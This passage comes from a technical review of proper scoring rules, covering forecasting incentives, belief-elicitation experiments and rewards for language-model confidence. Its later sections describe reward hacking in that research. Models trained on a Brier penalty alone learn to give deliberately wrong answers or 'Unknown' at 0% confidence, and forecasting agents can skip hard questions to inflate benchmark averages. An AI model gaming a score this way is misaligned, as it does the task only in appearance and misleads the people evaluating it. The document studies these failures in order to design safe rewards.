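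Oesterheld and colleagues prove that switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't remove the problem, because every such rule has cases in which exactly one honest forecast exists but another report scores better. They also show that, if the forecast's influence on the outcome varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad family, the best report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports of 0 and 100%. In their simulations with the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than 5–10% were common. Those simulations used simple invented worlds, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be for real banks or markets. For yes-or-no events on which the forecast has limited influence, one can design a rule whose best report is as close to honest as one likes, but this isn't possible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules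 for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model of yes-or-no forecasts.

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the stated chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing then prevents them. A forecast of many cases therefore makes itself false, and so does a forecast of few, because many cases occur without distancing. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct, because the announcement affects only whether officials impose distancing.

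An ordinary proper rule can reward misreporting when forecasts determine which policy is tried, because only the forecast for the chosen policy can be scored. Suppose an official must choose between a policy with a 50% chance of success and one with a 10% chance, and will choose whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the official picks the first policy and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first policy has only a 5% chance, the official picks the second. The forecaster is then scored only on the honest 10% forecast for the second policy, which has an expected penalty of 0.09.

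Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. The first rewards the forecaster for how well the official's decision turns out, plus a suitably scaled proper score. The second scores the forecaster on an estimate of the squared gap between the forecast $q$ and the true chance $p$, leaving out the $p(1-p)$ term that tempts the forecaster to make events predictable. For instance, if the same forecast applies to two independent events with outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, the product $(q-y_1)(q-y_2)$ equals $(q-p)^2$ on average. This estimate can't be made from a single event, so the second fix needs more data than the Brier score.

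### When the forecaster dislikes risk

Even with no bonus, no rival and no influence, a forecaster may prefer a safe payment to an uncertain one that is slightly larger on average. Suppose a forecaster is paid one dollar minus her Brier penalty and believes the chance of rain is 80%. An honest report earns her 96 cents if it rains and 36 cents if it doesn't. Reporting 50% earns her 75 cents in either case.

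Economists describe such a person with a utility function, which gives the value she places on each amount of money. If she is risk-averse, each extra cent is worth less to her than the one before. The square root has this property, and with it her expected utility is

$$0.8\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2} + 0.2\sqrt{1-q^2}$$

| Stated chance | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment | Expected utility |
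|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75¢ | 75¢ | 75.0¢ | 0.866 |
| 0.74 | 93¢ | 45¢ | 83.6¢ | 0.907 |
| 0.8 | 96¢ | 36¢ | 84.0¢ | 0.904 |
| 0.9 | 99¢ | 19¢ | 83.0¢ | 0.883 |

Her best report is about 74%. Compared with reporting her true belief, this lowers her average payment by less than half a cent and raises her payment on dry days by 9 cents. If she believed the chance of rain was 20%, she would report 26%. Risk aversion therefore moves reports towards 50%, whereas contests move them towards 0% or 100%.

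The calculation applies the square root to the payment alone. If she instead thinks of the payment as a tiny addition to her savings, a few cents of risk hardly matter and her best report is almost exactly 80%.

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, named probability weighting as a second reason why people might misreport when a researcher pays them by a squared penalty. Probability weighting means treating a probability as larger or smaller than it is when making a choice. They proposed estimating both distortions and correcting for them afterwards. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, extended proper scoring rules to modern theories of how people treat risk. They first ask each person about events whose chances are known. If someone says 74% for an event with an 80% chance, the researcher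 can read a later 74% from that person as 80%. This takes many extra questions, because each person needs a separate correction.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, instead changed the payment to a chance of winning one fixed prize. After the outcome is known, the researcher draws a random number, and the forecaster wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. When the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, her chance of winning is $1-(q-y)^2$. The 96 cents and 36 cents of the earlier example become a 96% and a 36% chance of the same prize, or 84% overall. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, she does best to maximise her chance of winning whatever her attitude to risk, and she does that by reporting honestly. Sandroni and Shmaya use the same principle, with the Brier score as one of their examples.

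Hossain and Okui (2013) found in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the published version of the paper, that participants' answers were closer to the true probability under the lottery method than under payments based directly on the squared error. Each participant used both methods. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found the same in *Replication*, where separate groups used each method. Economists soon came to prefer the lottery method, but these comparisons showed only that it did better than its predecessor, not whether people were honest because of the incentives.

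### What people do when they see the payoffs

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, students saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer would select the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then stated the chance that the selected urn was red. At this stage the right answer was the number on the screen, so the researchers could tell whether a report was false, which is impossible when a belief is private. Students could win \$8 under Hossain and Okui's method.

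The researchers told every group in this part of the study that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the prize. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned. The first group read how the lottery worked and could see, for any report they considered, their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. After each round, they also saw the chances they had earned. The second group had all of this and a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The third group had only a short description of the lottery in words. The fourth knew only what the prize was and that reporting their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning it.

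| What students learned about the payoffs | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the given chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Apart from those helped by the calculator, the students who knew the most about the incentives were therefore the least honest. Only 15% of those who saw the exact chances gave the right number in every round, compared with 50% of those who had only the assurance. The false reports missed the given chance by about 17 percentage points on average.

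Students who saw the exact chances tended to misreport towards 50%. When the given chance was not 50%, 54% of their false reports fell between it and 50%, and 33% fell on the side of the nearer extreme. Students who had only the assurance showed no such tendency.

A fifth group of students began with only the assurance and then saw, after each round, the chance of winning that their reports had earned. As they learned the payoffs, the share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This change happened within one group, so differences between the groups can't be the whole explanation.

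These students gained nothing by misreporting. If the given chance was 80%, an honest report gave an 84% chance of the prize. Reporting 70% lowered that to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents in an \$8 lottery. But the screen showed the chance of winning separately for each urn, and reporting 70% changed those chances from 96% and 36% to 91% and 51%. A student who didn't weight the two by how likely each urn was would see a 5-point loss and a 15-point gain. One student explained that a report of 50% won the prize 75% of the time whichever urn the computer selected, so they mostly reported 50%.

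The calculator was meant to help with this weighting, and with it the pull to the middle disappeared. But when the given chance wasn't 50%, 39.8% of reports were still false, compared with 52.8% among students who saw the exact chances and 20.3% among those who had only the assurance. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports in the group that saw the exact chances to trouble combining the two figures, and 37% to some other feature of the incentives. They attribute the remaining 38% to the task itself, because the rate among students who had only the assurance was 38% of the rate in that group. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the 37%, since the lottery method should have removed its influence and students who were more cautious in separate gambles were no more likely to misreport.

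To test whether the payoffs alone caused the misreporting, the researchers asked 162 other participants to choose directly among eleven pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances of winning as before, without mentioning beliefs or honesty. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a safer pair, whose two tickets had more similar chances of winning.

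Danz and colleagues found the same effect without lotteries, in an online test that based payments directly on the squared error. Seeing the payoffs increased false reports, particularly for given chances other than 50%, with 39.2% false among participants who saw the payoffs and 25.6% among those who didn't. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found more false reports when participants saw the incentives of another common method, and attributed the increase to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the experiments on this question in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

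The same pattern appeared in a weaker form when the students made harder guesses, after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. When the correct answer was well away from 50% but not close to certainty, students who saw the payoffs said exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students who didn't see them. These results help answer the objection that repeating a number from a screen is an odd test of belief.

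Danz and colleagues also tested real uncertainty by repeating a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. They asked people how likely they were to have come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Among those who didn't see the payoffs, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and could have been chance. The researchers conclude that displaying the payoffs can hide a real difference in confidence. But each group had only about 70 people, and the two gaps differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so this is much weaker evidence than the urn experiment.

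Telling people only that honesty pays best gave the most accurate reports, so it seems an obvious solution. Danz and colleagues accept that it produces better data but are uncomfortable with it, because experimental economists want incentives to cause the honesty. Only one of the 60 students who were given just this assurance asked to see the payment rule afterwards. The others may have been honest because they trusted the researchers or because giving the number on the screen came naturally, in which case almost any formula might have produced the same reports.

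The description in words is a compromise. It contains enough for a mathematically minded student to work out the payoffs, and its rate of false reports was not significantly different from the rate with the assurance alone. Danz and colleagues also suggest asking simpler questions with larger differences in reward, such as which outcome is most likely, or whether its chance is above 30%, though the answers give less information about what a person believes.

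The students in these experiments changed their reports after learning the payoffs, and their scores got worse. A change in a forecaster's reports is therefore not enough to show that it is optimising the rule. The reports must also move towards those that earn more under the rule. A fair test also needs a comparison group that is told only that honesty earns the most, because that statement may account for most of the honesty that a researcher would otherwise credit to the formula.

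## What changes when the forecaster also chooses the answer?

Every forecaster so far has put a probability on an event that someone else named, such as rain or a red urn. Some tests of language models work the same way. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a search engine) receives a yes-or-no question about an event whose outcome is now known. It may use only information published before a chosen date. It returns the probability that the answer is yes, which the researchers grade with the Brier score.

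An agent that knows this rule decides only which probability to state. It faces no trade-off and does best by stating the probability it believes, unless it has one of the outside motives from the previous section or can influence the event.

For most questions people ask chatbots, the model writes both the answer and the confidence. If only the confidence is scored, the model does best by choosing an answer whose correctness is easy to predict. It can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

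### A perfect score for nonsense

Let $p$ now be the chance that the model's answer is correct. If the model states $p$ honestly, its expected Brier penalty is still $p(1-p)$, but the model can now change that penalty by giving a different answer.

Suppose a user asks who painted a little-known portrait. The model has a best guess, but it could also name an unlikely painter or write a string of random letters:

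| Answer | Chance of being correct, honestly stated | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 60% | 0.24 |
| Unlikely painter | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Random letters | 0% | 0 |

The unlikely painter gets about a fifth of the best guess's penalty, and the random letters get a perfect score every time. "I don't know" with 0% confidence also gets a perfect score if the grader marks it as wrong. A serious answer gets one only if the model is certain of it and right.

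The Brier score is still strictly proper here, since for each of the three answers the honest confidence beats any other. But it measures only how well the model can tell whether its answer is right, and anyone can tell that about random letters. Tan and colleagues call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking, which means answering wrongly or giving up on purpose, with low stated confidence, because the score pays for it. (Models trained on the Brier score alone did learn to do this, as the next section describes.)

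The penalty $p(1-p)$ is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so an answer with a 90% chance of being correct has the same penalty as one with a 10% chance. If a question has only two possible answers, their chances add up to 100%, so the model neither gains nor loses by choosing the less likely one.

With three or more options, a forecaster can improve its score by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. *WorldReasoner* (2026), another benchmark for forecasting agents, includes multiple-choice questions on which the Brier score uses only the agent's confidence in the option it selected. An agent that could rule out one option would get a perfect score by selecting that option with 0% confidence. The benchmark also reports accuracy, which would reveal the wrong answers, but the agent would still rank first on Brier score alone.

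### Paying for correct answers

Damani and colleagues avoided this by combining the Brier penalty with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer, as described earlier. Under this joint score, a correct answer with stated confidence $q$ earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The expected score is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting, and the model avoids it by stating $q = p$. The expected score is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. In the portrait example, the best guess now has an expected score of 0.36, the unlikely painter 0.0025 and the random letters 0.

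Damani and colleagues state this as a theorem with two parts. For any answer, reporting honest confidence gives the highest expected reward. Among answers reported with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct gives the highest expected reward. They add that this isn't obvious, because one might expect a reward for accuracy and a penalty on confidence to conflict.

Damani and colleagues explain that $p$ in the theorem describes the uncertainty of a model with limited information and computing power. Once the model has named a painter, the answer is either right or wrong, so no chance remains in the answer itself.

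The expected score, $p^2$, always rises with $p$, but slowly at first. Raising an answer's chance of being correct from zero to 10% adds only 0.01, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A model therefore has little reason to work on questions it will probably get wrong. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that this score hurt exploration on hard questions during training, so they added a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected score then becomes $p + p^2$, and the step from zero to 10% adds 0.11 out of a maximum of 2, which is more than five times its previous share of the maximum.

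### How heavily the penalty can count

A developer who cares a great deal about calibration might want the Brier penalty to count for more. If it counts $k$ times, the expected score for an honest answer is

$$p - kp(1-p) = p\left[1 - k(1-p)\right]$$

Random letters at 0% confidence still score zero, so a serious answer is worth giving only if the bracket is positive, that is, if $p$ is above $1 - 1/k$. When $k$ is 1 or less, every answer with any chance of being correct is worth giving. When $k$ is 2, giving up has the higher expected score if the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. When $k$ is 4, that threshold rises to 75%.

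The logarithmic score has the same problem even with a weight of 1. The expected score is then $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for $p$ between 0 and about 0.648.

| Score | Honest answer, $p = 0.4$ | Honest answer, $p = 0.9$ | Nonsense at 0% confidence | Giving up pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0 | $p$ is below 1 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0 | never |
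| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.08 | 0.72 | 0 | $p$ is below 0.5 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | −0.27 | 0.57 | 0 | $p$ is below about 0.648 |

Under the last two scores, a model scores best by answering easy questions seriously and giving up on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this, because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves enough on the questions it attempts.

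Sometimes a developer wants a model to give up on doubtful questions, for instance where a wrong guess would spread a falsehood. Setting $k = 1/(1-t)$ in the formula makes giving up the better choice whenever the best answer's chance of being correct is below $t$. Tan and colleagues describe a general way to build scores with a threshold, but their threshold is where the honest score starts to rise, and answering beats giving up only at a higher probability. With $k = 2$, the honest score falls until $p$ reaches 25% and then rises, but it stays negative until 50%. A model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being correct would therefore lower its expected score by making that answer slightly worse, but raise it by giving up.

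### Why a model can prefer to be wrong

If the Brier penalty counts twice, a model that states low confidence can score higher with a wrong answer than with a correct one. At a stated confidence of 10%, a correct answer scores $1 - 2 \times 0.81 = -0.62$, while a wrong one scores $-0.02$. If the penalty counts once, the correct answer scores higher at the same confidence, with 0.19 against $-0.01$.

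Improving an answer raises the expected score exactly when a right answer scores higher than a wrong one at the model's stated confidence. If the model's chance of being correct rises slightly and it updates its confidence to match, the update itself barely changes the expected score, because the old confidence was already the best report and reports close to the best one score almost as well. Nearly all of the change comes from the few cases that move from wrong to right.

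Damani and colleagues turn this into a test for any proper rule. Let $S(q,1)$ be the penalty on confidence when the answer is correct, $S(q,0)$ the penalty when it is wrong, and $\lambda$ the reward for a correct answer. A better answer never lowers the expected score if and only if

$$S(q,1) - S(q,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } q$$

For the Brier score, the left side is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1 - 2q$, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. The same reward is enough for the spherical score. For the logarithmic score, the left side is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough.

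Barring very low confidences can still make the logarithmic score safe. Tan and colleagues multiply the penalty by about 0.19, so that the honest score rises with confidence above 1/203. Their model can't report a confidence below 1/202, so it never reaches the range where choosing an answer more likely to be wrong would raise the score.

### Which scores are safe in general

Damani and colleagues' reward for a correct answer is the same at every level of confidence. In Tan and colleagues' more general set-up, it can vary. Let $f(q)$ be the reward when the answer is correct and $g(q)$ the reward when it is wrong, both smooth formulas. They prove that a model can never gain by misreporting its confidence or by giving a worse answer exactly when

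$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} = h(q) \le 0 \quad \text{for } 0 < q < 1, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

Here $f'$ and $g'$ are the rates at which the two rewards change as the stated confidence rises, $h$ is the shared ratio, and $0^+$ means a confidence just above zero.

The part about rates makes the score proper by balancing small gains and losses, as explained earlier. At 80%, for example, a small increase in confidence must lose four times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one.

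The part about $0^+$ protects accuracy by requiring a correct answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero. As confidence rises, the reward for a correct answer never falls and the reward for a wrong one never rises, so a score that meets this requirement near zero meets it at every confidence level. With a Brier penalty multiplied by $k$, a correct answer near zero confidence earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, which again gives $k \le 1$.

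If $h(q)$ is below zero at every confidence, giving the best answer with honest confidence is strictly better than any alternative. The usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has $h(q) = 0$ at every confidence. It meets the conditions, and the model never gains by giving up, but it can state any confidence without changing its reward.

The conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, because a model can always make its answers worse. Suppose the Brier penalty counts double and the model has an answer with a 40% chance of being correct. It could state 5% every time, give that answer one time in eight, and write gibberish otherwise. It would then be correct 5% of the time, matching its stated confidence, and its expected score would be −0.045, compared with −0.08 for always giving the answer and stating 40%. Tan and colleagues use this mixing strategy to show that a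 model can exploit any score that falls as $p$ rises, even over a short range. Writing gibberish every time would score higher still, at zero. The honest score is convex in $p$, so over any range it peaks at one end, and partial sabotage never beats both full sabotage and a serious answer.

Damani and colleagues' score only just meets the condition at zero confidence, where right and wrong answers earn the same. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worry that this could make training sensitive to the mix of questions. They try counting the Brier penalty at one third, which puts a correct answer two thirds of a point ahead at zero confidence. This also weakens the incentive to report confidence accurately, because misreporting by ten percentage points lowers the average score by 0.0033 instead of 0.01. They also try a score that gives every correct answer at least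 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

### Safe scores as collections of tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends tests that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. These tests are similar to Schervish's bets, from the section on why the Brier score rewards honesty. Answering has an expected score above zero exactly when the chance of being correct is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

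Now suppose a model states one confidence and a computer enters it in many such tests with different thresholds, answering wherever the stated confidence is above $t$ and abstaining elsewhere. If threshold $t$ carries weight $w(t)$, the model's total is

$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt \qquad \text{or} \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,w(t)\,dt$$

depending on whether its answer is correct. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe score is a collection of this kind, with perhaps a constant added to each reward, provided that the constant for correct answers is at least as large.

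With the weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, a correct answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$, which is Damani and colleagues' joint score. Answering with random letters at 0% confidence earns zero because it amounts to abstaining on every test. A serious answer earns more because the computer enters it only in tests where its expected score is positive.

Weighting every threshold equally gives a score of $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. This score has no lower limit, so a wrong answer stated with near certainty receives a very large penalty, much as under the logarithmic score. But a correct answer never scores less than a wrong one at the same confidence, so the forecaster gains nothing by giving up. A developer can therefore punish confident errors as severely as desired. The ordinary logarithmic score is unsafe because it penalises correct answers stated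 with very low confidence.

Safe scores also differ in which mistakes they penalise more. The joint score, like the Brier score, penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. But if the true chance is 70%, the equal-weight score falls by about 0.014 on average when a model says 60% and 0.022 when it says 80%, so the model loses less by erring low. Tan and colleagues order safe scores by this difference, from those that penalise overconfidence less to those that penalise underconfidence less.

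### Stating a probability for every answer

Another way to remove the trade is to ask for a probability for every possible answer, as Brier did with cold, normal and warm weather, so that the model has no answer to choose. Suppose it honestly gives three painters chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over all three, so the expected penalty is $1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54$. If the model instead gives all three painters 0%, its error on the true painter is 1, so its penalty is at least 1. Putting 100% on a string of random letters raises the penalty to 2.

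Open-ended questions have too many possible answers to list, so researchers usually ask for one answer and one confidence. But the same formula still works if the model may leave some of its probability unassigned. Suppose it names one painter, gives him his honest chance $p$, and leaves the rest unassigned. If he is the right painter, the score is $-(1-p)^2$. If he isn't, the model loses $p^2$ for the wrong name and a further 1 for having given the true painter no probability, so the score is $-1-p^2$. The expected score is

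$$-p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)(1+p^2) = p^2 - 1$$

This is Damani and colleagues' $p^2$ minus one point, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect which answer is best. Chandak and colleagues derived their score this way from the multi-outcome formula and noted that it was equivalent to Damani and colleagues' reward. A complete Brier score already contains the extra point for a correct answer, as the penalty for giving the true answer no probability. The trade appears only when the score uses just the confidence in the chosen answer.

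Chandak and colleagues also call their version the Brier score. Readers of a paper on language models therefore need to check the formula to see whether "Brier score" means a penalty that lets nonsense answers score well or a reward version that avoids this problem.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) used the version with several answers to test AI agents on a replay of three months of news. For each question, an agent could name up to five outcomes, with probabilities that added up to no more than 100%. The score runs from 1 for complete confidence in the right outcome to −1 for complete confidence in a wrong one, and an agent that assigns no probability gets 0. If the stated probabilities are honest, the expected score is the sum of their squares. An agent that gives one outcome 60% has an expected score of 0.36. Naming a second outcome with a 30% chance raises this to 0.45,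 so the agent has a reason to reveal its second guess too.

### Choosing which questions to attempt

Even if a model can't improve its score by writing a bad answer, it may still do so by not answering. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* averages the Brier score over questions with a valid forecast, and *WorldReasoner* averages over forecasts for which the score is defined. If an agent fails to produce a usable forecast on the hardest questions, deliberately or not, those questions don't count toward its average.

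Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two models always state honest confidences:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average Brier penalty on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% correct | 60% correct | 0.13 |
| Model B | 90% correct | not attempted | 0.09 |

Model B has the better average, but Model A has a lower penalty on the questions both attempted (0.02 against 0.09) and also gets 30 of the hard questions right. The two averages can't be compared because they cover different sets of questions.

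A fixed score for each missing answer prevents this. If both models receive the joint score and get zero for each question they skip, Model A averages 0.66 and Model B about 0.41. An honest attempt has an expected score of $p^2$, so skipping never helps. On yes-or-no questions under the plain Brier score, a penalty of 0.25 for each missing forecast works the same way, because the expected penalty for an honest forecast is never higher than 0.25.

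These remedies assume honest confidences. Under the joint score, the expected result $p^2 - (q-p)^2$ equals $q(2p-q)$, which is negative, and so worse than making no forecast, when the stated confidence is more than twice the real chance. An agent that says 70% when it is right 30% of the time would do better to skip the question. Several agents in *FutureSim* had negative scores, so an overconfident agent that skipped questions could have overtaken an equally overconfident one that attempted everything.

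One agent there, based on the model Qwen3.6 Plus, was selective and forecast only 36.7% of the questions, while all the others attempted every one. Goel and colleagues gave zero for missing forecasts, then compared the agents again on the questions that all of them had attempted, and the ranking didn't change. The second comparison is fair to every agent on the questions it includes, but the selective agent's choices determine which questions those are, and they may have excluded questions that would have shown differences between the other agents.

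## Does training on a scoring rule teach models to exploit it?

Under the Brier penalty alone, a model scores best by giving answers sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. But training might never teach a model this strategy, because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model happens to produce. Tan and colleagues tested this by training small language models on the same questions under different rewards.

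Most of their results come from Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with about three billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence from 0 to 100. They trained it with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question (here eight), compares each response's reward with the group's average, and makes the better responses more likely. Training ran for 500 steps of 64 questions each.

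The questions came from four sets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems, and DeepMath's are harder. HotpotQA gives the model ten short texts, two of which contain the information it needs. A modified version removes two texts at random. A third of its questions keep both relevant texts, a third lose one, and a third lose both, so the model has to rely on what it already knows.

When the Brier penalty was the only reward, the model's accuracy fell to at most 0.03% in every group of questions. This included the easy BigMath problems, 95% of which it solved when rewarded only for correctness. The logarithmic penalty alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero.

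Rewards that combine correctness with a penalty had more varied effects, as the accuracies on modified HotpotQA show:

| Reward | Both relevant texts kept | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (the joint score) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
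| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The joint score barely changed accuracy, but doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's correct answers by 16% on the easiest questions, 45% on the middle group and 54% on the hardest. Tan and colleagues take the steeper loss on hard questions as a sign that the model was choosing which ones to get wrong. A model that had simply become worse at reading might have lost similar shares in all three groups. They also found responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 in the model's output at the end of training.

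Answering "Unknown" looks reasonable when both relevant texts are missing, and Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should respond then. But the model also lost almost ten percentage points on questions it had all the information to answer.

The logarithmic penalty did more damage than the doubled Brier penalty. Under the logarithmic penalty, a model gains by giving up instead of making an honest attempt when its chance of being correct is below 65%. The threshold is 50% under the doubled Brier penalty. The maximum gain is also larger under the logarithmic penalty, at 0.31 points compared with 0.125. When Tan and colleagues reduced the logarithmic penalty just enough that giving up no longer gained points, accuracy returned to roughly what the correctness reward had produced.

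### How giving up takes over

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and says so. Among its eight responses to that question, some are right, some are wrong, and one happens to be "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Their rewards are:

| Reward | Right, at 40% | Wrong, at 40% | "Unknown", at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.36 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0 |
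| Correctness minus twice Brier | 0.28 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the Brier penalty alone, "Unknown" receives the highest reward in the group, so training makes it more common. Even when no answer in the group is "Unknown", the wrong answers score better than the right ones, so training favours them. As accuracy falls, the model's calibrated confidence in its answers falls too, which widens the gap between the scores for wrong and right answers. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores −0.81 and a wrong one −0.01.

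Under the doubled penalty, training favours both right answers and "Unknown". Right answers earn the most, but "Unknown" earns more than the average attempt, which earns −0.08. If the model can learn to solve the problem, its chance of being right may rise past 50% before it starts routinely answering "Unknown". If its confidence instead drops below 25%, right answers earn less than wrong ones, so the reward no longer favours accuracy.

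Under the joint score the average attempt earns 0.16, so "Unknown" becomes less common.

A model can learn to exploit a scoring rule without knowing the formula or intending anything. It only has to produce the higher-scoring response occasionally, and training then makes that response more likely.

### Why the damage varied between question sets

The same two unsafe rewards that ruined accuracy on DeepMath hardly affected it on HotpotQA. The figures below are averages over the difficulty groups within each set:

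| Question set | Correctness only | Joint score | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 68% | 67% | 67% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 66% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| DeepMath | 45% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Modified HotpotQA | 42% | 42% | 29% | 9% |

Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work, but their results suggest a possible answer. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones can only attempt everything or give up on everything. Giving up scores better if the model's overall accuracy is below a threshold, which is 50% for the doubled Brier penalty and about 65% for the logarithmic one. Accuracy held up fairly well on BigMath and HotpotQA, which are above both thresholds, but fell sharply on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, which are below both.

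This is only a rough match. There are just four question sets, and the accuracies in the first column come from the end of training, when the model had already improved. Still, it would explain why the model's accuracy on BigMath's hard problems fell by less than half a percentage point under the doubled penalty. The model solved only 32% of those problems, so a model that weighed each one separately might have been expected to abandon many of them.

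Another possibility is that the model was nearly certain about the hard problems it could solve and had almost no chance on the others. Giving up on a problem with a 2% chance of success gains only 0.02 points, so training would have reinforced it only weakly. But under the Brier penalty alone, the model gave up even on the easy BigMath problems, where an honest attempt at 95% confidence loses only about 0.05 points. Giving up is the best response to every question under that reward, so the model could learn it as a single habit. Under the doubled penalty, it would have had to learn when to give up, which is harder.

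Modified HotpotQA may have made that easier to learn, since a model can notice that the texts it needs are missing. That would fit the results, which were partial and selective losses on Modified HotpotQA but total collapse on DeepMath.

Tan and colleagues trained two other small models, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and report that the results largely agreed with the theory. They trained these models on fewer question sets because they lacked computing power.

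### What training on a safe score achieves

Damani and colleagues, who proposed the joint score, used it to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model related to Tan's main one. The training data was 20,000 questions from their own modified version of HotpotQA. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second copy with the usual reward, and a separate classifier to predict which of that copy's answers were correct.

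| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from the classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Joint score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The joint score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point but greatly improved calibration. It also did slightly better than the classifier, which requires training and running a second large model.

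The copy trained with the correctness reward was wrong 37% of the time. Its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, which is what a model with that error rate gets if it claims 100% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correctness reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it didn't penalise overconfidence.

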